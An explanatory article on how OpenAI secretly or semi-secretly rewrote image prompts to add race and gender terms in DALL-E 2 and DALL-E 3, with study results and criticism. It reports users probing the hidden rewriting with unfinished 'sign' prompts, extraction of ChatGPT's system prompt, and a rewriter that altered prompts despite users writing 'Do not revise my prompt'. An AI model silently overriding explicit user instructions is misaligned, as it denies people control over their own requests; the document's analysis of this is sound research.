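# Hidden Prompt Rewriting for Demographic Diversity in Image Generators before Gemini

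## How adding words to a prompt changes who appears in the picture

Hidden prompt rewriting changes what an AI image generator draws without changing the generator itself. The user types a description, called a prompt, and software rewords it out of the user's sight before sending it to the image model, the neural network that makes the picture. From July 2022, OpenAI rewrote prompts this way for its DALL-E image models so that a request for "a firefighter" would return people of more than one race and gender. Google built a similar feature into its Gemini assistant and paused it in February 2024, after users got pictures of Black German soldiers in the Second World War.

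### Where the default output comes from

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI previewed in April 2022, generates a picture in two stages. *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes a first network (the prior) that converts the caption into a list of numbers representing the content of a matching picture, and a second (the decoder) that produces an image from that list. The decoder starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

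When a prompt asks for a person without stating race or gender (an underspecified prompt), the picture still has to show someone in particular, so the model fills the gap with associations from its training data. The resulting mix of people is the model's default output. OpenAI's April 2022 risk document reported that "a builder" produced men and "a flight attendant" produced women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reprinted the document's images of flight attendants and lawyers, and attributed the pattern to the pictures and captions that OpenAI had collected from the internet.

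The training data do not seem to fully explain a model's default output, though. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures of "a person" with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image model. Men made up 65% of them, although men and women were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from the training data. The share of White faces, by contrast, was lower in the generated pictures (47%) than in the sample (63%). The comparison is rough because the sample is a small part of a vast dataset.

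The skew toward men has not faded steadily with newer models. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, and 76.4% showed men. Men appeared in 81.0% of SDXL's pictures, a higher share than for either earlier version, and in 70.1% of its successor's. Women hold 48% of American science jobs but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version.

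### Data, weights or prompt

A company that dislikes its model's default output can change the training data, the model's weights (the numbers in the network that are set during training), or the prompt.

OpenAI first tried to correct the training data, because its own filtering had made the data less balanced. It had removed violent and sexual images before training DALL-E 2. In a test on GLIDE, an earlier image model, the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women for "a ceo", and the filtered version produced almost only men. The filter had removed more pictures of women, perhaps because the internet shows women in sexualised contexts more often. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

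The remedy, which OpenAI published in June 2022, was to make the surviving pictures count for more. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of what remains is cats. Counting every dog picture twice during training restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and weighted each picture by

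P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequency. This met the narrow goal of matching the unfiltered data, but the model trained on that data already tended to show CEOs as men.

Changing a model's weights can alter who appears in the picture more than adding words to the prompt does. AlDahoul and colleagues trained twelve variants of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picked a variant at random for every picture. The share of women among pictured doctors rose from 5% to 50%. But this method requires access to the weights, twelve datasets, and twelve rounds of training.

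Rewriting the prompt works on any model that accepts text, and the company can switch it on or off immediately. It's also the most superficial fix, because it leaves the associations inside the model unchanged.

### Rewriting step by step

In its simplest form, word insertion, the procedure runs like this:

1. The software detects whether the prompt asks for a person. "A firefighter" does; "a fire engine" doesn't.
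2. It checks whether the user has already stated race or gender. "A female firefighter" leaves only race open.
3. For whatever is open, it draws a value at random from a target distribution, the mix of people that the rule aims to produce.
4. It inserts the result, so that "a firefighter" becomes, say, "a Black female firefighter".
5. The image model draws from the new text. If the user wants four pictures, the software repeats the draw for each, or all four will show the same combination.

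A language model can also rewrite the whole prompt instead of adding a word or two. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes ChatGPT doing this for DALL-E 3.

Suppose, for illustration, that an image model draws a man for "CEO" 90% of the time when nothing is added to the prompt. A user who asks for four independent pictures then gets four men with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the software picks a gender at random for each picture, with equal odds, and the image model always follows that choice, the probability falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The real share of men may have been higher than 90%. *See how biased AI image models are*, on href.leiden.digital, reports that Luccioni and colleagues found white men in 97% of DALL-E 2's pictures for prompts like "CEO" or "director".

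Now let the detector fire on only 60% of requests. Women then make up 34% of the pictures, not 50%:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

In general, the share of women is d·t + (1 − d)·b, where d is the detection rate, t the target share and b the default share. This average makes the system look more effective than it is, because a missed request leaves all four of its images at the default share. With a detection rate of 60%, four requests in ten go through unchanged, and most of those users still see four men. Across all users, the chance of an all-male set is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 66%, or 30%.

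The formula also assumes that the picture will match the inserted word. Usually it does, but *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that when the prompt specified a man or a woman, 5% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed the opposite gender. Such mismatches seemed more common with Stable Diffusion.

### Which mix to aim for

Choosing the added words at random requires target proportions, which engineering doesn't determine. A company could aim to reflect the world's population, the goal OpenAI stated in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* in July 2022. It could also give every group an equal share, use workforce statistics so that pictures of an occupation match the people who do the job, or match the population of the user's own country.

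These targets differ widely for firefighters. Matching the world's population or showing men and women equally would put women in about 50 of every 100 pictures. Matching the American workforce figure that Gupta and Brown use would put them in 8. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, cites German figures of 11% women among volunteer firefighters and under 3% among professionals. On race, an equal split over the six groups that AlDahoul and colleagues used would make 17% of the pictured firefighters White, whereas about 58% of Americans were White and not Hispanic at the 2020 census.

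Whether a model's output needs fixing can depend on the target. Between 0% and 6% of the firefighters that Gupta and Brown's models drew were women, which is close to the share in the American workforce but far below an equal share. In the United States 92% of hair stylists are women, but SDXL drew women 31% of the time, which is too low by every target on the list.

Peinl complains, with some justice, that the literature on bias in image models assumes without argument that equal shares are desirable. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, respond by making the user declare a target. Their software records the target and, if it concerns skin tone, checks the pictures against it. Measuring bias also involves choosing a target. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares current models with US census shares and acknowledges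 that its summary score presupposes a desired distribution. Relative to those shares, Google's Imagen-4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where the census share exceeded 5%.

### Tests of the mechanism

An early version of the idea added a moral sentence to the prompt without naming a particular race or gender. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". They wrote 246 prompts, generated nine pictures per prompt with each of three small or open models, and scored the results from 0 (as many men as women in every profession) to 1 (only one gender in each). For professions, adding the sentence lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion, from 0.90 to 0.80 for DALL-E-mini and from 0.68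 to 0.43 for minDALL-E.

These gains are modest, since a score of 0.71 still corresponds to a split of roughly 85 to 15. A bigger problem is that a control sentence unrelated to gender, "if compassion is the basis of morality", moved DALL-E-mini to 0.71, further than the sentence about gender did. The software that sorted the pictures by gender also agreed with human raters only 78–85% of the time. In some cases the bias reversed, with Stable Diffusion drawing more women than men as police officers. Picture quality mostly stayed acceptable, but for Stable Diffusion's pictures of professions, the number of acceptable ones fell from 8.5 in nine to three in nine. Bansal and colleagues said they were not arguing that the method reduces bias effectively in practice.

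A later test supports their caution. Nizam and Davis ran the method on a Stable Diffusion variant with 30 occupations and a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin. Dark skin appeared in 77% to 93% of the pictures, depending on the status of the job, which was further from the target than with no intervention. They argue that captions seldom mention light skin, because people treat it as the norm, but do mention dark skin, so a model trained on them responds strongly to words for dark skin and hardly at all to words for light skin. If that is right, adding the words for each skin tone equally often need not produce a balanced set of pictures. Nizam and Davis got much closer to the target by fixing in advance how many pictures each group would receive.

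AlDahoul and colleagues tested a process very similar to the five steps above. They placed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, between the user and SDXL. GPT-4 checked whether the text included a profession, who was practising it, whether the text included a country, nationality, race or ethnicity, and whether the person was female, male or unknown. The system then added a random race, gender or both where the user had not specified them.

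| Profession | Women, SDXL alone | Women, with GPT-4 | White, SDXL alone | White, with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.9% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Pilot | 0.5% | 50.0% | 78.4% | 16.9% |
| Nurse | 99.3% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 16.4% |
| Security guard | 0.1% | 50.4% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

This is about as clear as such results get, and the rule corrects imbalances in every direction. It lowered the share of women among nurses and cut the share of security guards who were Black from 88% to 18%. Some groups were further from their targets: 9% of the doctors came out as Latinx and 24% as Middle Eastern, where the target was 17% each. Either SDXL drew the wrong people or the classifier, which was least accurate on Latinx faces, misread them. A larger limitation is that the test covers plainly named professions, which a detector is unlikely to miss.

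Peinl's 2025 study used harder prompts and gave the language models more freedom. ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral each rewrote 41 prompts, usually as four separate descriptions, for three open image models. Including a baseline from the unmodified prompts, the study produced 2,460 pictures. For job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of non-white people rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%, and the share of women rose from 39% to between 44% and 49%. The figures for women understate the change, because all-male and all-female sets had partly cancelled out in the original average. Twelve of the original job prompts had produced four people of one gender. Of these, none lacked the rarer gender after Claude rewrote them, one did after ChatGPT's rewriting, and seven did after Llama's. The differences between language models deserve little weight, since there were only four pictures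 per prompt.

Nobody had given these language models a numerical target. Most of them specified two women and two men for doctors, but at most one woman for soldiers. Peinl finds this subjectively right, and perhaps it is, but it means the gender balance changed with the occupation without anyone having set it.

The rewriting also took time. On the university's own hardware, the language model needed about 20 seconds, longer than the 14 seconds the image model took to draw four pictures. Smaller language models took about half a second, but one kept producing prompts that called for "diverse representation", which a picture of one person cannot show.

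Rewriting worked worst on long, specific prompts. The language models identified problems in prompts that needed no changes. For example, they removed the gun from "a soldier with a gun", and one rewrite emphasized birds so much that SDXL drew two people with bird heads. Peinl suggests that an extra instruction might make the language model leave detailed prompts alone, but did not test one.

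## DALL-E 2 in 2022: race and gender words added without notice

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 that would make its pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The change applied "at the system level" whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI's one piece of evidence that it worked was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

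Two days later the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling credits. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) described the change in almost the same words, with "CEO" as the example this time. OpenAI did not explain the technique in either place. "System level" could mean an edit to the prompt, a different way of sampling from the model, or a filter that picks a varied set from a larger batch of finished pictures.

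### What "12x more likely" could mean

OpenAI did not publish the number of people in its evaluation, the prompts, or how often those people had called the pictures diverse before the change. Without that last number the ratio means little. A rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both 12x. (The starting share can't have been above 8.3%, since 12 times anything larger is more than 100%.)

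The question was also easy to say yes to, because one person can be enough to make a set of pictures "include" diverse backgrounds. Suppose users judged sets of four, the number DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt, and called a set diverse if it contained at least one woman. For a prompt that produces men 98% of the time, 8% of sets would pass. If the software then picked a gender for each picture at equal odds, 94% would pass, which is 12 times as many. A 12-fold increase is therefore believable for a technique that works very well on very skewed prompts, but it is just as compatible with one that left seven sets in eight looking uniform.

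### The unfinished sign

Users worked out the likely method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a blogger, entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to the end of some prompts.

Others ran versions of the same test. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* (2022) printed results for "person holding a sign that says", credited to "Benjamin", and for "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", credited to "Richard", presumably the researcher Richard Zhang. Some of the signs showed a word for a race or gender. It isn't clear who had the idea first.

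The test works because the prompt is an unfinished sentence, which the added words complete. If the company's software adds "black woman" to the end of "a photo of a teacher", the model draws a Black woman teaching. If it adds the same words to "a person holding a sign that says", the model writes them on the sign, because it receives a single string with nothing to mark where the user's text ends and the software's begins.

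The sign test gave good but not conclusive evidence that words were being added. Offert and Phan note that DALL-E 2 often produced the right letters in the wrong order, so reading a sign could require a generous guess. People post striking results rather than dull ones, and nobody reported how many signs carried gibberish or an unrelated word. A model trained on photographs of demonstrations might also put "black" or "woman" on a placard when neither word had been added to the prompt. The obvious control is a comparison of the same prompt before and after 18 July, but neither Offert and Phan nor The Daily Beast describes one. The test also misses any word that the software puts at the start or in the middle of a prompt.

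The prompt in Baio's version, "A sign that spells", doesn't describe a person, so on OpenAI's own account the technique should not have changed it. Perhaps the software that looked for people was less selective than the announcement implied.

OpenAI confirmed to New Scientist that it added terms to prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

### What OpenAI left out

In its confirmation, OpenAI did not disclose the list of words, how the software recognised a request for a person, how often it added words, or whether it chose them separately for each of the four pictures. OpenAI also did not explain how it had divided the world's population into races.

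The weights themselves raise a puzzle. About half the world is male, so about half of the added gender words should have been "man" or "male". Yet the words that Offert and Phan list include neither, and "white" is missing as well. They give examples and not a count, and someone hunting for hidden diversity terms may not bother to post a sign that reads "man". Another possibility is that OpenAI added words only for groups that the model drew too rarely. If a prompt produces 10% women by default, adding "female" to 44% of requests and nothing to the rest brings women to about 50%:

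0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 10% ≈ 50%.

Such a rule would not help with a prompt like "nurse", where men are the ones missing. The signs can't show which design OpenAI used.

### Complaints about accuracy

Some users cared more about control over the pictures than about their diversity. Max Woolf, a data scientist, complained that DALL-E 2's pictures now followed prompts less closely. On OpenAI's forum, a user who started the thread *Would pay to use the original DALL-E 2, not the downgraded one* complained that a single added word "changes the whole outcome a ton" and ruined comparisons with earlier tests. The user admitted that nobody could be certain OpenAI had downgraded the model.

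For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, researchers typed gender words into DALL-E 2's prompts themselves and found that pictures for "female announcer" showed mostly East Asian people and varied little. DALL-E 2's pictures also matched image search results more closely when the gender fitted the stereotype, as with male CEOs, male roofers and female nurses. These findings don't prove Woolf's complaint, but they do mean that inserting "female" could change more than the person's gender.

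A more serious charge was that the software overrode what users had asked for. In *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a forum thread from the day of the announcement, one post linked to pictures for "Mario as a real Italian man" that apparently changed the stated ethnicity. If so, the software had failed to check whether the user had already specified an ethnicity. Another post called the example "quite bad", though it is only one prompt. "Beautiful women" had previously returned white women, and one poster partly defended the new behaviour by suggesting that it was better described as having "no default ethnicity".

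### Did it work?

Outside tests of DALL-E 2 seem to contradict one another unless those run on OpenAI's website are separated from those run through its API, which came later and let other software send prompts directly. OpenAI never made clear whether it added words to prompts in both.

*A Friendly Face* is the best evidence about the DALL-E 2 website. It uses pictures generated in October 2022 and doesn't name the interface, but they probably came from the website. DALL-E 2 returned them in batches of four, as the website did, and OpenAI was still testing the API with several customers in September, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Three annotators judged 24 portraits of "a person" and 384 more with an adjective, such as "a wealthy person". They found a more even spread of skin tones than in pictures from two rival systems, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.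 But DALL-E 2 still drew more men than women, for the plain prompt and for every group of adjectives.

The result is mixed for OpenAI. The comparison is with other companies' models, not with DALL-E 2 before July, so the more even skin tones may have had another cause. The surplus of men is harder to explain, since "portrait of a person" is about as easy a prompt as the software could have received. Either the software added gender words to only some requests, or the weights didn't have the effect OpenAI intended.

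Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) were more positive on this point in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. When they asked DALL-E 2 for people in various occupations, the pictures showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards. They took their examples from the "first page of results", so they probably used the website. They gave no counts for these pictures, so their finding can't be compared with the 12x figure.

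The API's results look like they came from a different product. In *Stable Bias*, a project begun in early 2023, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prompted three systems for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 professions, and DALL-E 2's pictures were the least diverse. Women held 47% of American jobs in the middle fifth of those professions, ranked by share of women. For that fifth, only 6% of DALL-E 2's pictures resembled those the systems produced when prompted for a woman, compared with 32% and 23% for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

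The often-repeated figure of 97% white men for "CEO" and "director" comes from this project, but the researchers did not label anyone's race or gender. They generated pictures from prompts that varied the gender and ethnicity, used software to group the ones that looked alike, and then checked which group each picture of a professional most resembled. More than 97% of DALL-E 2's CEOs and directors matched a single group. That group had been formed mostly from pictures whose prompts had "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity, and "man" or no gender. None of those prompts included the word "woman".

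These numbers are very hard to explain if word insertion was working. If half of the added gender words had been female, women would have appeared in about half of the pictures from modified requests. Since at most 3% of the CEOs were not white men, the software would then have modified no more than about 6% of the requests. Yet OpenAI had chosen "CEO" in July as its example of where the technique applied.

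When the prompts named gender and ethnicity, DALL-E 2's pictures were about as varied as Stable Diffusion's, so the model was not ignoring the words. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not add words to prompts sent through the API, or had stopped doing so by 2023. Luccioni and colleagues knew about the July announcement, but acknowledge that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

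A second test through the API supports the same conclusion. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures of "a person" showed men, almost none of its CEOs or computer programmers were women, and for 72% of the occupations no picture showed a Black worker. The share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of the actual share in the American workforce for only eight of 43 occupations.

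The 97% figure probably measures DALL-E 2's default output, which was the baseline for OpenAI's 12x claim, so it does not refute that claim. But it also suggests that companies building products on the API got the kind of pictures OpenAI had said it was correcting, and there is little evidence that the correction worked on the website.

### The arguments over a quick fix

In The Daily Beast, Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the technique "a band-aid" because the model's defaults were as biased as before. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it a sticking plaster. Both descriptions are clearly accurate, and the API results show the bias that the technique was hiding. Whether they count as criticism of OpenAI depends on what else the company could have done. Fiesler thought the change was better than nothing, since users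 see the pictures, not the inside of the model.

OpenAI replied that it works on bias at several levels, and it had already reweighted DALL-E 2's training data before it began adding words to prompts. Posters in the forum thread wanted it to go further and build a better dataset. This would have required retraining a large model at great expense, just as a million people were about to get access. A better dataset also might not have been enough. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL favoured men even though its training data looked balanced.

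Adding race and gender words was also a limited fix. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 drew a simpler, more worn-down house for "an African man standing next to a house" than for an American man. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the picture showed her listening to someone else, which didn't happen when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Added words can't help in these cases because the user has already named the group, and the stereotype is in the house or in who is speaking.

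The secrecy is harder to defend, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society both objected to it. OpenAI had announced that a technique existed, but users could not see what it had done to their own requests. In the forum thread, even a poster who sympathised with the aim wrote that "while representation matters, so does consent". Researchers also could not tell whether they were measuring the model alone or the model plus hidden words. Showing the final prompt beside the picture would have largely met both objections with very little effort.

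Offert and Phan write that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They think this reflects a belief that large image models are complete representations of visual culture, so any remaining fault must lie in what people ask for. In their view, the model's skew toward white people portrays, with "devastating accuracy", the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture, and is not a statistical error. They argue that hidden keywords conceal this just as the company starts charging for the product.

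They are right about the timing. Their claim about OpenAI's beliefs is less convincing, because OpenAI reweighted the training data and, in the same announcement, promised more research into how such models reflect bias in their data, which suggests it thought the model could be improved. "Accuracy" is doubtful as well. In the professions that Luccioni and colleagues tested, the share of women in DALL-E 2's images was far below their share of the actual workforce. Without access to the training pictures, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model was reproducing an imbalance in them or adding to it.

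## DALL-E 3 in 2023: a language model told to state descent and gender

OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023 and, unlike with DALL-E 2, users could read what its software had added to their requests. DALL-E 2's software had only inserted terms such as "female", but ChatGPT wrote a new description of the whole picture and was instructed to state the descent and gender of every person in it.

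### From request to picture

The user typed a request to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. ChatGPT turned the request into captions, four by default, and DALL-E 3 generated one image from each.

Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, asked ChatGPT for a "super posh pelican with a monocle" watching the Monaco Grand Prix. ChatGPT wrote captions for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and added yachts and a harbour he hadn't mentioned. OpenAI wanted the extra detail because detailed prompts tend to give better pictures. OpenAI's system card, its document on DALL-E 3's risks, lists other uses for the same step: removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects generically, and "grounding people with specific attributes", where "grounding" means adding specifics to a vague prompt.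 Since ChatGPT was already rewriting requests, OpenAI needed only a few more lines of instructions to have it add race and gender.

In November OpenAI opened DALL-E 3 to developers through the API, where GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023) presented the rewriting as a way to get better pictures and said developers couldn't turn it off. Microsoft offered the same model on its own cloud, and its *Learn how to work with the DALL-E models* explicitly lists reducing bias among the reasons for the rewriting.

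### Half hidden

Users hadn't asked for the changes, and OpenAI told ChatGPT not to list the captions in its replies. But users could click on a picture to read its caption, and the API returned the final text to developers in a field named "revised_prompt". In 2022, users had needed trick prompts about signs to learn a few of the added words.

Some of the rewriting was still meant to be hidden. The instructions that users later extracted told ChatGPT to "silently modify" descriptions of real people, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt alone. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "essentially a stealth moderation system". People who used another company's app saw the revised prompt only if that company chose to display it. A caption also shows what the language model added but not the target distribution behind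 it. Nizam and Davis's software, by comparison, stores its target percentages and their source with each rewritten prompt.

Users could see the rewritten prompt more easily than they could prevent the rewriting. They had no setting to turn it off and could only ask the language model to leave a prompt unchanged, which it might not do. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer who found a picture too elaborate added "Do not revise my prompt", but the software revised the prompt anyway. Microsoft recommended telling the model that the user needed to test the tool with extremely simple prompts.

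### The instructions for drawing people

Outsiders know the exact wording only from the extracted copies. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed the October 2023 version and noted that different accounts yielded the same text, which would be unlikely if ChatGPT had made it up. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the text, but it did confirm in the system card that it addressed bias by tuning the system prompt. One of the card's sample captions also describes a crowd of protesters "of various genders and descents", a phrase odd enough to make the extracted text look genuine.

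The October version told ChatGPT to include "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". ChatGPT was not to give everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race, and its choices were to be "grounded in reality". It could use "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three, and it had to keep the number of people the user asked for.

Conitzer and Leben print part of a December 2023 version in an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It bans the words "various" and "diverse" altogether and specifies equal probabilities for descent: "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability." The October version gives no proportions, and neither version gives any for gender. Equal probability also differs from OpenAI's approach in DALL-E 2, which weighted the added words by the world's population.

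The instruction was also badly specified. Its examples of descent were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If ChatGPT had treated them as a complete list, white people would have had two of the six places and East Asians none. Telling a language model to use equal probabilities also doesn't make it do so. A program can draw words at random with fixed weights, but a language model tends to write whatever its training makes likely. ChatGPT also had no access to the captions it had written for other users, so it couldn't balance new captions against them.

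Conitzer and Leben doubt that equal shares are the right aim. An equal split across five official racial groups would make 20% of the pictured doctors Black, compared with 6% of actual American doctors.

The October instructions preserved more about fictional characters than about real people. ChatGPT was not to alter "fictional character origins", which would cover users' 2022 complaint about an Italian Mario. For real people, it had to replace the name with a generic description that kept only gender and physique, and replace revealing titles, so that "president" became "politician" and "Pope" became "religious figure". Taken literally, these rules turned a request for a pope into a request for a man of unstated ethnicity, whose descent ChatGPT then had to supply. In practice, the results varied. In OpenAI's own examples, Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician",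 while Kim Jong-un became "a political leader". The October instructions had no exception for historical scenes, where researchers later measured errors with a dedicated benchmark.

Conitzer found in January 2024 that OpenAI had removed the diversity rule from ChatGPT's instructions. In the version of 15 February, the rule with the same number is about copyrighted characters. Conitzer and Leben don't know why OpenAI removed the diversity rule, but the removal can't have been a reaction to the outcry over Gemini, which came a month after Conitzer's finding.

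### The score OpenAI settled for

OpenAI had tuned the instructions after a trial in which an early DALL-E 3 drew people who were mostly white, young and female. The predominance of women is surprising because DALL-E 2 had so often drawn men. OpenAI had since loosened a training-data filter that had removed many pictures of women, which may explain some of the change. The trial also counted pictures that users had requested, so the figures reflect users' tastes as well as the model's default output.

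To test the rewriting, OpenAI scored whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. It compared the original system prompt with a tuned one, and tried passing the rewritten prompts through a second language model.

| Second rewriting step | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
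| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which gained 3.2 of the 16.3 points available, or about a fifth. The company knew of a much better rewriter but left it out because a second model would have made the system slower and more complex. That decision is understandable for a product in which people wait for each picture.

OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so 64.0 doesn't mean the system handled 64% of prompts correctly. They also appear to measure the rewritten text rather than the pictures. For the pictures, OpenAI printed rows of veterinarian images from before and after the tuning but gave no counts.

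### Potato kings and a Japanese park

OpenAI also published some of its failures, including over-grounding, the addition of attributes where they don't belong. For a scene of tiny potato kings, one rewritten caption placed "a middle-aged Filipino man" and a freckled white woman among the potato citizens. The October rules against describing non-humans in human terms and against changing the number of people look like fixes for this kind of mistake.

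Adding a single word to a caption could change parts of the picture that the word didn't describe. OpenAI compared two captions for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The pictures differed in the man's ethnicity and also in the blurred scenery behind him. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, since two pictures from the same caption would differ too, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same random starting point for both. But the effect resembles what Bianchi and colleagues saw in DALL-E 2, where the word "African" changed the house behind a man.

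Attributes also spread from one person to another. In OpenAI's example, a woman of unstated race plays the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist also looked Asian, but calling him African did not make her look African. This may be why the instructions required a descent for each person, since stating the violinist's race would keep the guitarist's from influencing it. It also means that a rewrite describing only some of the people can skew how the others look, and by different amounts for different groups.

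The language model could also add stereotypes. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used the API to request images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, and examined the revised prompts. "Diverse" was the most common added word, although every request had already named a country. "Traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for images that showed traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others.

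That gap probably overstates the effect of the word "traditional". GPT-4 added it to 88% of the cooking prompts, where it may often have described the food, and to only 1% of the prompts about working on a laptop. Cooking pictures were also among the most likely to show traditional dress, so the activity alone could produce much of the difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro put people in traditional dress nearly as often as DALL-E 3 did (26% of pictures against 31%), which suggests that OpenAI's rewriting was at most part of the problem.

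### Outside tests that disagree

Outside tests of DALL-E 3 produced opposite results about whom it drew. For *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 pictures for each of 30 occupations through the API, with prompts as short as "a Doctor", and sorted them by hand. Women outnumbered men in 28 of the 30 occupations, making up 78% of CEOs, 73% of pilots and 83% of astronauts. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew only men as CEOs.

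The revised prompts show that GPT-4 had specified at least some of these women. It turned "A Doctor" into a medical professional "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender". When Hammad and Sowah added a sentence forbidding any modification, GPT-4 still changed the prompt, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

Baum and Villasenor (2024) found the reverse in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They asked for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 young men who appeared to be white. The sample is small, but a run of 20 would occur less than one time in twenty if fewer than 86% of such pictures showed white men. None of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

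Baum and Villasenor found that the prompt "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", while the rewrite of "rich people" did not mention diversity. Even with "diverse" added, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a range of skin tones. Peinl found that rewrites worked better when they described specific visible features than when they just added "diverse".

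*A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Sathe, Jain and Sitaram, 2024) reports a third test that also produced mostly men. Software labelled 751 of the 1,016 generated pictures of people at work as men, 123 as women and 142 as undetermined. The labels seem sound, since a manual check of 100 found no errors. The pictures were more mixed by race, with 49% labelled Caucasian, compared with 89% for SDXL.

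Something other than the rewriting may have produced that racial mix. Sathe and colleagues got similar figures from DALL-E 2 when they had it replace robots with humans in existing pictures: 739 men, 141 women and 38% Caucasian. OpenAI announced API prompt rewriting as a new feature of DALL-E 3, so DALL-E 2 probably didn't have it.

| Test | Interface | When | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
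| Hammad and Sowah | API | After February 2024 | "a CEO" | 78% women |
| Baum and Villasenor | Not stated | March–April 2024 | "a successful person" | 20 of 20 apparently white men |
| Sathe and colleagues | API | By 2024 | "A human subject whose occupation is…" | 751 men, 123 women |

The date and the interface together could explain the conflict between the first two. OpenAI had removed the diversity rule from ChatGPT by January 2024. If Baum and Villasenor used ChatGPT, they were testing a system that no longer had to state anyone's descent or gender, which is consistent with their captions. The API had its own rewriting step, and the phrase "in descent and a woman by gender" suggests that GPT-4 was still following a similar rule there. According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safeguards. Hammad and Sowah mention an earlier Australian test in which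 only 29.7% of the medical professionals DALL-E 3 depicted were women, compared with 82% of the doctors and surgeons in their own test. They suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two tests.

The API also generated only one image per request. When ChatGPT wrote four captions together, it could make two of the CEOs women. Through the API, GPT-4 wrote each caption without seeing the others, so if it specified a woman each time to avoid the stereotype, most CEOs would be women. Avoiding stereotypes can't fully explain the results, because Hammad and Sowah's list also includes nurses, receptionists and housekeepers, and all but at most two occupations had a female majority. Either GPT-4 favoured women in general or DALL-E 3 drew them when the caption left gender open. Counting the genders named in the revised prompts would help to settle this, but Hammad and Sowah published only examples.

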